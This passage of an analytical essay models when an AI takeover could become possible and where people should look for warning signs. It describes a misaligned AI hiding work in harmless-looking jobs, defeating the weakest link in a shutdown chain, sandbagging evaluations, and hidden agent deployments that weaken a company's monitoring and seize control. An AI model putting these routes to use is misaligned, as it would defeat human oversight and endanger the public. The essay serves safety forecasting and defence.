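The economic evidence therefore supports the idea that a route is ready only when its slowest component is ready. It gives less support to the other assumptions behind the readiness dates: that extra strength in one component is useless, that components improve independently, that required levels stay the same, and that progress is smooth.

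### Strong abilities in place of weak ones

In the example, coherence keeps doubling after month 16, so by month 24 the AI has four times as much as it needs. This surplus doesn't change the formula's result. A real AI might use the surplus to find a plan that relies less on its weaker abilities.

Much technological progress has worked this way. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling the soil, which farmers once did by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now do with a satellite-guided tractor. The task is the same, but it no longer takes much muscle. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey expects people to build new sequences of tasks in which AI is very good at every step, much as they restructure jobs around what it does well.

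An AI that was poor at persuasion but excellent at administration could, for instance, run an ordinary company and divide the work into jobs that each looked harmless. If this halved the level required for recruiting, the AI would reach it at month 16 instead of month 24, and the scenario would become possible eight months earlier without any improvement in the AI's persuasion.

Strong abilities can also make up for a weak one without any change of plan. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that must complete a series of steps in order. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and then check the result. The firm can also give AI several consecutive steps, called a chain, and have a person check only the final result. For example, a data scientist might ask AI for a finished report and let it find the data and run the analysis.

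In one example, AI succeeds at three consecutive steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Considered separately, the first two steps take less human time if a person does them, and using AI only for the third brings the total to 35.4 units of human time. Giving AI the whole chain takes 15.6 units, even though only about a quarter of its attempts succeed. Each failed attempt takes the firm four units of checking time, so it can keep trying and still save time.

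A misaligned AI could risk failure in work it does in private, such as writing software or comparing plans, but not when approaching a general, who might report it. Strong abilities are therefore most likely to make up for weak ones where failure has little consequence and nobody notices it.

### Components that speed each other up

The example gives each component its own fixed doubling time. In practice, progress on one component can free up effort for the others.

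Gans and Goldfarb model a worker who has a fixed amount of time and whose output quality is the quality of every task multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the saved time on the remaining tasks and does them better. They call this the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can give more thought to strategy.

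Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks, and machines take over two of them without any change in quality. The worker now has four hours for each remaining task instead of two. If quality rose in proportion to time, both would become twice as good, and the value of the product would quadruple. Someone who looked only at the machines' abilities would have expected no improvement in quality.

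An AI with many copies could shift them in the same way. In the takeover example, coherence and funding are both ready by month 16, when recruiting still has a gap of 2. If the copies working on money and planning then switched to recruiting and cut its doubling time from eight months to four, the scenario would become possible at month 20 instead of month 24. Extra copies would help less if the delay came from something they couldn't speed up, such as the time people take to trust a new employer.

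Gans and Goldfarb also find that partial automation can raise workers' pay, because the tasks left to people become more valuable. This could work against an AI that was trying to do without people. As the number of technicians fell, those who remained would become harder to replace and could ask for more money or concessions.

AI companies direct their effort at bottlenecks too. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick notes that models improved rapidly at mathematics once it had become an obvious barrier. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for a single problem that holds back a whole system. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's simulations because new ideas in their model improve machines across all tasks, whereas real businesses have strong reasons to concentrate on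 whatever is holding them back.

But companies concentrate on what holds back their products, which may not be what holds back a takeover. They can sell a model that keeps to a long plan or a robot that can handle cables. They have much less reason to make a model better at hiding from investigators. Commercial research should therefore speed up coherence, funding and robotics more than stealth. An obstacle that nobody profits from removing may last longer than the size of the current gap suggests.

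AI that does AI research could speed up several components at once. In the example, if every doubling time halved at month 8, coherence would be ready at month 12, recruiting at month 16 and robots at month 31. The order would stay the same, and the scenario would become possible eight months earlier. If the research improved only software, coherence would still be ready at month 12, but recruiting would keep its old pace and delay the scenario until month 24, as before. The effect therefore depends on whether the research speeds up the slowest necessary component. *Asking some of the right questions* makes a similar distinction, listing more jagged capabilities as a reason for less worry about AI catastrophe, but a particular strength in coding or AI research as a reason for more. Jones and Tonetti's simulations can't show how large this effect would be because, as Coey points out, they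 don't separate ideas about AI from other ideas.

### Required levels that move

A gap can also close because the required level falls. An official who already follows an AI's recommendations without checking them doesn't have to be persuaded of anything, and an army that has automated its drones has fewer pilots who could refuse an order. This could happen without anyone deciding to trust AI more. In Demirer and colleagues' chains, a firm saves time by checking fewer intermediate steps as models become more reliable. A misaligned model would then have more room to do something else during the unchecked steps.

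Better defences raise the required level. If it doubles every r months, the component is ready after

log₂(g) / (1/d − 1/r) months

as long as r is longer than d. If the required level rises as fast as the AI improves, or faster, the gap never closes. For recruiting, with its gap of 8 and doubling time of eight months, the results are:

| Required level for recruiting | Recruiting ready at month | Scenario possible at month |
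|---|---|---|
| Halves every 24 months | 18 | 18 |
| Stays the same | 24 | 24 |
| Doubles every 24 months | 36 | 36 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 72 | 54, with robots |
| Doubles every 8 months | never | 54, with robots |

In the last two rows, better defences against recruitment make robots the bottleneck, even though robots improve at the same rate as before. These defences gain 30 months in this case, but once the robot route is the first to be ready, making recruitment even harder gains no more time.

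In cybersecurity, Anthropic recently tried to raise the capability level needed for a successful attack before a new AI ability spread. According to *Five Things* (2026), the company's own testers concluded that its Mythos model had gone from helping people hack to combining several software flaws into an attack without human guidance. Anthropic gave defenders a head start in using the model.

How much time defenders gain from a head start depends on what they manage to repair. According to interest.co.nz, a hacker has to find only one flaw, while even Mythos probably can't find every bug in every system. If an AI can choose its target, the capability it needs to break in depends on the least protected system that would serve its purpose, so repairs to the average system may hardly change that requirement. But if the AI needs one particular system, such as the one that monitors it, repairing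 that system could gain a lot of time.

### Progress in jumps

Steady doubling is a convenient assumption, but even steady improvement in AI can produce sudden changes in how people use it. Demirer and colleagues show this with a firm that has two steps to complete. The first takes a person six units of time and is hard for AI. The second takes a person eight and is easy for AI. AI's quality, α, is its chance of success at the easy step, and its chance at the hard one is α¹¹. For each level of quality, the firm picks the arrangement that takes the least human time. Their cost formulas give these results:

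| AI quality, α | Best arrangement | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | A person does both steps | 14.0 |
| 0.70 | AI does the easy step | 11.7 |
| 0.90 | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both steps as a chain | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | AI does both steps as a chain | 4.5 |

Raising quality from 0.70 to 0.90 saves 1.3 units of time, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95, an improvement a quarter as large, saves 3.0. The second gain is larger because it crosses what Demirer and colleagues call a reorganization threshold. Above a quality of about 0.92, the firm does best to let AI do both steps instead of doing the hard one by hand. Someone tracking only the time saved would see little change for a long while and then a large one.

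The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, a firm has two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does best to use no AI, and the work takes 28 units of human time. When the same steps are reordered so that the two easy ones are adjacent, AI can do them as a chain, and the total falls to about 24. Likewise, a plan that requires an AI to deal with a person at every second step may be much harder to automate than one that leaves all dealings with people to the end, even if the AI's scores on the separate abilities are the same in both cases.

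Demirer and colleagues compared the model with data on which parts of people's jobs AI now does. The steps that AI does tend to be consecutive, and AI is more likely to do a given step when it also does the neighbouring ones. They had to use a language model to order the tasks in most occupations, but the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. This is good evidence that neighbouring steps affect each other, but showing that the gains arrive suddenly would require following firms as AI improved.

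AI's abilities may also jump. In an interview with Sana Labs, Mollick says that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a sudden leap at tasks AI had been bad at, though progress is steadier most of the time. METR has found evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) disputes this picture.

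A jump in one component brings a takeover closer only as far as the next slowest component allows. If a new training method closes the whole recruiting gap at month 10 of the original example, the scenario still isn't possible until month 16, when coherence is ready. If the method arrives at month 17, everything else on the route is ready and the scenario becomes possible immediately, so the same breakthrough is more dangerous when it comes later.

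### When breaking one link is enough

The comparison with the economy has an important limit, because an attacker has to break only one of the links that production needs. For this reason, Jones thinks weak links may bring AI's risks forward while delaying its benefits.

*Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, describes the delay before explosive growth as time in which humanity might deal with inequality and existential risk. In slides from May, Jones warns that harms can come quickly, and mentions Mythos and the automation of software engineering. The delay in the simulations applies to the benefits, so it gives people time to prepare only for dangers that also need every link.

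Suppose a port needs all ten of its systems to operate, and an AI becomes good enough to run one more of them every six months. The AI couldn't run the whole port until month 60, but it could close the port at month 6 if breaking a system takes about as much skill as running it.

A takeover falls between these cases. The AI can't carry out its plan until the slowest component is ready, so the readiness dates apply to its side. But it can look for the weakest point in whatever people would use to stop it.

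Shutting down a misaligned AI is also a chain of necessary tasks. Someone has to notice what it is doing, someone with authority has to decide to act, and the off switch has to work. Suppose an AI could evade the monitoring by month 30, talk the decision-makers out of acting by month 12, and keep running after an attempted shutdown by month 50. It has to block only one of these tasks, so people could lose the ability to stop it at month 12. Stronger monitoring and a better off switch wouldn't change that date.

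Separate, complete ways of stopping the AI would work better. If three independent teams could each detect the problem and shut the system down without the others' agreement, the AI would have to defeat all of them. If it could defeat the first by month 12, the second by month 30 and the third by month 50, people could still stop it until month 50. The AI would then be the side waiting for its slowest component. This assumes that the teams share no weakness, such as a common manager whom the AI could mislead.

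## Where should people look for warning signs?

A warning sign is useful only if it leaves people enough time to act. In the example timeline, whose numbers are invented, funding reaches its required level at month 12, strategic coherence at month 16 and recruiting at month 24, when the scenario becomes possible. Someone who waited for those levels to be reached would get 12 months' notice from funding, eight from coherence and none from recruiting. Robots would reach their required level 30 months after the scenario becomes possible, so they would give no warning.

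Nobody could know when funding was ready at month 12 that 12 months remained, even though funding seems to give the best warning. If recruiting doubled every 20 months instead of every eight, funding would still be ready at month 12, but the scenario wouldn't be possible until month 54. Further improvement in funding after that point wouldn't help predict when the other obstacles will go. Computing power gives no warning either, because the AI in the example has it from the start and it looks the same on the first day as on the day before the takeover.

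Recruiting is the binding component, so the scenario becomes possible at the moment recruiting is ready. An evaluator who waits for that moment has waited too long. The alternative is to act on partial progress. Recruiting reaches half its required level at month 16, one doubling time before it is ready, which gives eight months' notice. More generally, if a component sets the date and people act when it reaches a share f of its required level, they get

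notice = d × log₂(1/f) months

where d is the doubling time. If they need L months to respond, they have to act when

f = 2^(−L/d)

Suppose evaluators take three months to run and check their tests, and a government takes six more to do something about the results. The alarm then has to come nine months ahead:

| Component, if it sets the date | Doubling time | Level at which people must act |
|---|---|---|
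| Strategic coherence | 4 months | 21% of the required level |
| Funding | 6 months | 35% |
| Recruiting | 8 months | 46% |
| Robots | 18 months | 71% |

If a component is improving fast, its alarm has to go off while the AI still looks far from capable, which is when people are least likely to take it seriously. The alarm can also come too late if evaluators overestimate the level the AI needs. If the AI needs only half the recruiting ability they assumed, an alarm set at half the assumed level gives no advance warning.

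The AI may also find a way to do without the component that people are watching. Suppose a large employer lets AI systems direct its staff at month 17, so the AI no longer has to recruit anyone. Funding and coherence are already in place, so the scenario becomes possible at once, and the alarm at month 16 has given one month's notice instead of eight. The same decision at month 5 would have brought the date forward only to month 16, because coherence wouldn't have been ready before then. People should therefore watch for partial progress on the binding component and for new substitutes, especially once the other components are ready.

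### Counting the people an AI still needs

For a scenario in which AIs outlive humanity, Cotra proposes tracking how many people the AIs still depend on. In her debate with Lee, she said she would like someone to map everything that keeps the AIs running, from power stations to the chip maker TSMC's factories, and record which steps are done by people and which by machines. The researcher could then work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and repeat the calculation as automation spreads.

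She guesses that the number today is tens of millions. She most wants to know whether it is closer to a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because at the lower end a few helpers could be enough.

Suppose the number today is 20 million. Falling to 10,000 in ten years would take about 11 halvings, or one every 11 months. A worrying trend would therefore bring the count down to about 4.4 million in two years. If it were still close to 20 million, that would be evidence against a ten-year forecast. It wouldn't be conclusive, though, because Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many kinds of work at about the same time. The count could stay high for years and then fall quickly, which would make it a poor early warning.

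Researchers would also have to decide whether to count hours or people, and which workers to include. In the earlier example of workers spread across 500,000 sites, machines took over 99% of the hours, but the number of people fell by only about 90%. Hours would show progress sooner, but the number of people is closer to what matters for a takeover. Collier pointed out that the chips and energy that support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. A narrow count would leave out the farmers who feed the technicians, and a very broad one would include almost everybody. Either could reveal a trend if researchers kept the same boundary from year to year.

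Cotra thinks weaker milestones than complete self-sufficiency will probably be more useful to policymakers. One such milestone is the point at which the remaining people no longer need expertise and can just follow an AI's instructions. A population of AIs that needed 100,000 experienced chip engineers would be much more vulnerable to a strike than one that needed 100,000 people who could each be trained in a week.

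### Hands, output and repairs

Cotra and Lee agree on most of what to watch in robotics. Cotra would plot the quality of robot hands on one graph and the number of humanoids manufactured on another. She would also ask whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as output grows. If not, engineers are missing some knowledge, and it is much harder to predict when they will find it. Lee would watch how many robots there are and what they can do, and would pay particular attention to how much they cost and how easy they are to repair.

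They would interpret some results differently:

| What happens over the next few years | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Output of humanoids takes off, though the robots are mediocre | Supports her forecast | A sign that he was wrong |
| Specialised machines spread quickly, but humanoids stay rare | Supports her forecast if machines do more of the work that sustains AI | A sign that people will remain essential |
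| General-purpose robots stop improving | Moves her dates for the robot route later | Fits his forecast |

Rapid progress in specialised machines would make each of them more confident, so robot sales alone can't settle their disagreement. The number of remaining workers could settle it, because that number falls only if machines of some kind are replacing them.

Few humanoids do industrial work yet, so total shipments probably make robots look closer to replacing workers than they are. Better indicators would be the number of humanoids in industrial jobs and how long each one runs between repairs.

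Another kind of warning sign could be a sudden, large increase in the computing power developers use to train robotics models. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note in a series on neglected areas of AI safety, cites a finding by Epoch AI that the largest models for handling objects use only about 1% as much computing power in training as leading models in other fields. The constraint appears to be a lack of data, so a sudden increase would suggest that developers had found enough data to make it worthwhile. They could increase computing power about a hundredfold, or six to seven doublings, before catching up with other fields, without waiting for new factories.

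Another question in the note is when robots could operate at scale without human maintenance. Robots that could diagnose and replace one another's worn parts would be an important sign, because repairs are a large part of Lee's case for a slow transition.

### Recruits, money and long plans

*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* mentions several cases in which people came to believe that an AI was sentient, became emotionally attached to it and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. These cases suggest that some people will act on an AI's behalf, but not that an AI can find the helpers it needs and organise them. It would be much more worrying if an AI chose its own helpers, gave them different jobs and kept them working together for months.

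For funding, the best indicator so far is Andon Labs' test with real online businesses. The 15 businesses took in about 72 cents an hour each, so renting one eight-chip server at Amazon's price would have taken the entire sales of 67 such businesses. The assessment should change if a model covers its own computing costs from real customers for several months and keeps operating after a bank or a website closes its account. Even one profitable month would deserve attention, because people would want warning before a model reaches that point.

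For an AI that stays on its developer's machines, a more useful measure would be the share of the company's chips whose use its staff can account for, because income gives no information about such an AI.

For strategic coherence, one sign of better judgement would be if METR's staff adopted tests of AI ability that models had designed. Newsroom America reported that in November the staff considered none of the model-designed tests useful. Even if they started using such tests, that wouldn't show that models could anticipate an opponent.

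Evaluators know more about how well models finish long tasks, but an AI might not need a time horizon of 1,000 hours to complete a six-month project. Cotra (2026) argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that most long projects are collections of shorter ones, just as an arithmetic test with a hundred questions is a hundred 30-second tasks. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a project while others did the work, and written records could replace the memory of any single agent.

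The best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours, less than two doublings short of 80 hours. At the present rate, they would reach 80 hours in under six months and 1,000 hours in about 19 months. Cotra doubts that the method would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task. METR's horizon is also the length of task at which models succeed only half the time. But if she is even partly right, an evaluator who waits for a 1,000-hour horizon could miss the point at which long projects become possible. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring tasks by how long they would take a large team of people, which would better show which tasks can't be divided.

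### What can spoil the evidence

A test stops being informative when models can solve nearly all of it. METR's earlier collection had 19 software tasks that it expected to take people more than eight hours, and by February Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the two ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart. An alarm set at half the required level would give 3.6 months' notice, which is much less than that uncertainty.

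Cotra's forecasts changed with this evidence. In January she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought it would be over 100 hours, if METR could still measure it. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the 27 hours it reported in November, though close to her first forecast, doesn't show that the first forecast was better. Kinniment and colleagues say the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

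Smaller measurement choices also matter when the warning is so short. METR bases its human times on successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, equivalent to one to two months of progress.

Accurate tests can also miss a dangerous combination of capabilities. In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, point out that safety thresholds usually treat capabilities one at a time, although loss of control could result from several together. As an invented example, suppose a task requires both planning and deception, the chances of success at each are independent, and a developer raises the alarm when a model reaches an 80% chance at either. A model with a 70% chance at each would complete the task 49% of the time without setting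 off the alarm, while a model with 80% at planning and 30% at deception would set it off despite completing the task only 24% of the time.

Uuk and colleagues add that tests for loss of control tend to leave out ordinary abilities that a dangerous ability might depend on, such as running code and searching the web. They think testing each property separately could understate or overstate the risk. A threshold that covers several capabilities together would be better in principle, but developers would need to know how the capabilities combine, and Stix and colleagues find no consensus even on which ones are necessary.

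Stix and colleagues therefore suggest paying more attention to an AI's circumstances: where people use it and for what, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An AI that only transcribes old documents for an army is less of a concern than the same AI in a targeting system. An organisation can list its AI's permissions without knowing how capable the AI is. For a takeover through human institutions, one of the better warning signs may be a growing number of decisions that AI can carry out without anyone's approval. However, Stix and colleagues warn that people can lose control gradually, so it may be hard to tell when they have lost it.

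The AI might also interfere with the evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that help people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated. If a model might be doing badly on purpose, a low score no longer shows that it lacks an ability, though a high score still shows that it has one. Evaluators would then have to rely more on signs that a model can't easily fake, such as how many people still work at a power station.

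Even reliable evidence may not reach the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. The full evidence might not have settled whether AI research is speeding up, since much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. But without it, outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgement.

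### Will there be another clear warning?

In August Cotra wrote that the July attack on Hugging Face might be the last clear warning before a takeover. Compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, the attack seemed to her more than halfway to a full takeover. She thought agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden deployment inside an AI company within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

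From there, she thinks, the agents could weaken the company's monitoring and bring newer, more capable models to their side. People would keep supplying chips and handing over more of the work, until the hidden group controlled the company and the development of its future models. If governments and armies depended on those models by then, the group might be able to seize power outside the company too.

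She doubts that there will be another clear warning because the July agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have covered their tracks better if they had been worried about human investigators. She also thinks companies might play down future incidents.

If she is right, the number of known incidents could become misleading. Suppose agents attempt 10 hidden deployments in one year and people catch 80% of them, then agents attempt 40 the next year and people catch 10%. Known incidents fall from eight to four, which looks like an improvement, but unnoticed incidents rise from two to 36. A low count is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that the monitoring still works. Investigators could get this evidence by regularly staging their own attempts and checking how many the monitors catch.

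Sceptics such as Steckler expect physical change to be slow enough that people will have time to respond. Lee's forecast suggests the same, although he was discussing dates rather than warnings. If capable robots need decades to spread, people will see companies building them, and AIs will still depend on workers who could refuse to cooperate.

This is a strong argument about scenarios in which AIs have to survive alone. It is weaker against Cotra's scenario, because hidden agents could gain control of an AI company without any robots. However, the last part of her scenario depends on governments and armies handing over power, and Steckler's evidence that armies are slow to adopt new technology applies there. The main disagreement is therefore about how long it would take to go from controlling an AI company to controlling a country.

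People could observe much of that last stage even if they had missed everything before it, so some kinds of warning will probably still come after July. But these would be much less dramatic than an attack by hundreds of agents. A ministry that lets AI draft its orders, or a company that lets AI decide who gets its chips, may look as if it is merely becoming more efficient. By the time people recognised the pattern, they might be relying on the same AI systems to tell them whether anything was wrong.

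### Watching the wrong component

Concentrating on the component that seems to be the bottleneck would save money and attention, but it can delay the warning until it is too late. If people in the dated example believe that robots are the bottleneck and wait until robots reach half their required level, they raise the alarm at month 36, a year after the scenario became possible.

A safer policy is to raise the alarm when every component of any one route has reached at least half its required level. The next table compares this policy with watching only robots or only recruiting, also at half the required level. The first row is the original example, and each of the other rows changes one growth rate.

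| What sets the date | Scenario possible at month | Notice from robots only | Notice from recruiting only | Notice from whole routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting (original example) | 24 | 12 months too late | 8 months | 8 months |
| Coherence, because recruiting doubles every 5 months | 16 | 20 months too late | 6 months | 4 months |
| Coherence, because it doubles every 8 months | 32 | 4 months too late | 16 months | 8 months |
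| Robots, because recruiting doubles every 20 months | 54 | 18 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| Robots, because they double every 6 months | 18 | 6 months | 2 months | 6 months |

Watching only robots fails in three of the five cases. Watching only recruiting gives some notice in all five, but just two months in the last case, when robots improve unexpectedly fast. Watching whole routes gives at least four months in every case and doesn't require knowing which component is the bottleneck. When the last component on a route reaches half its required level, it still has to double before the route is ready, so the notice lasts at least as long as that doubling takes, provided the growth rates hold and the estimates of the required levels are right.

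Four months may still be too short. People who needed nine could set the alarm lower. In the second case, a quarter of the required level would give eight months and an eighth would give 12. A lower setting would also cause more false alarms. Stix and colleagues worry that using "loss of control" for minor failures could make others sceptical of the real danger. People can usually recover from the damage done by an alarm that comes a year early, but one that comes a year late may be useless.

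No alarm of this sort covers a route nobody has thought of, so some effort should go into looking for new ways an AI could get what it needs, even if that means measuring the known components less precisely.
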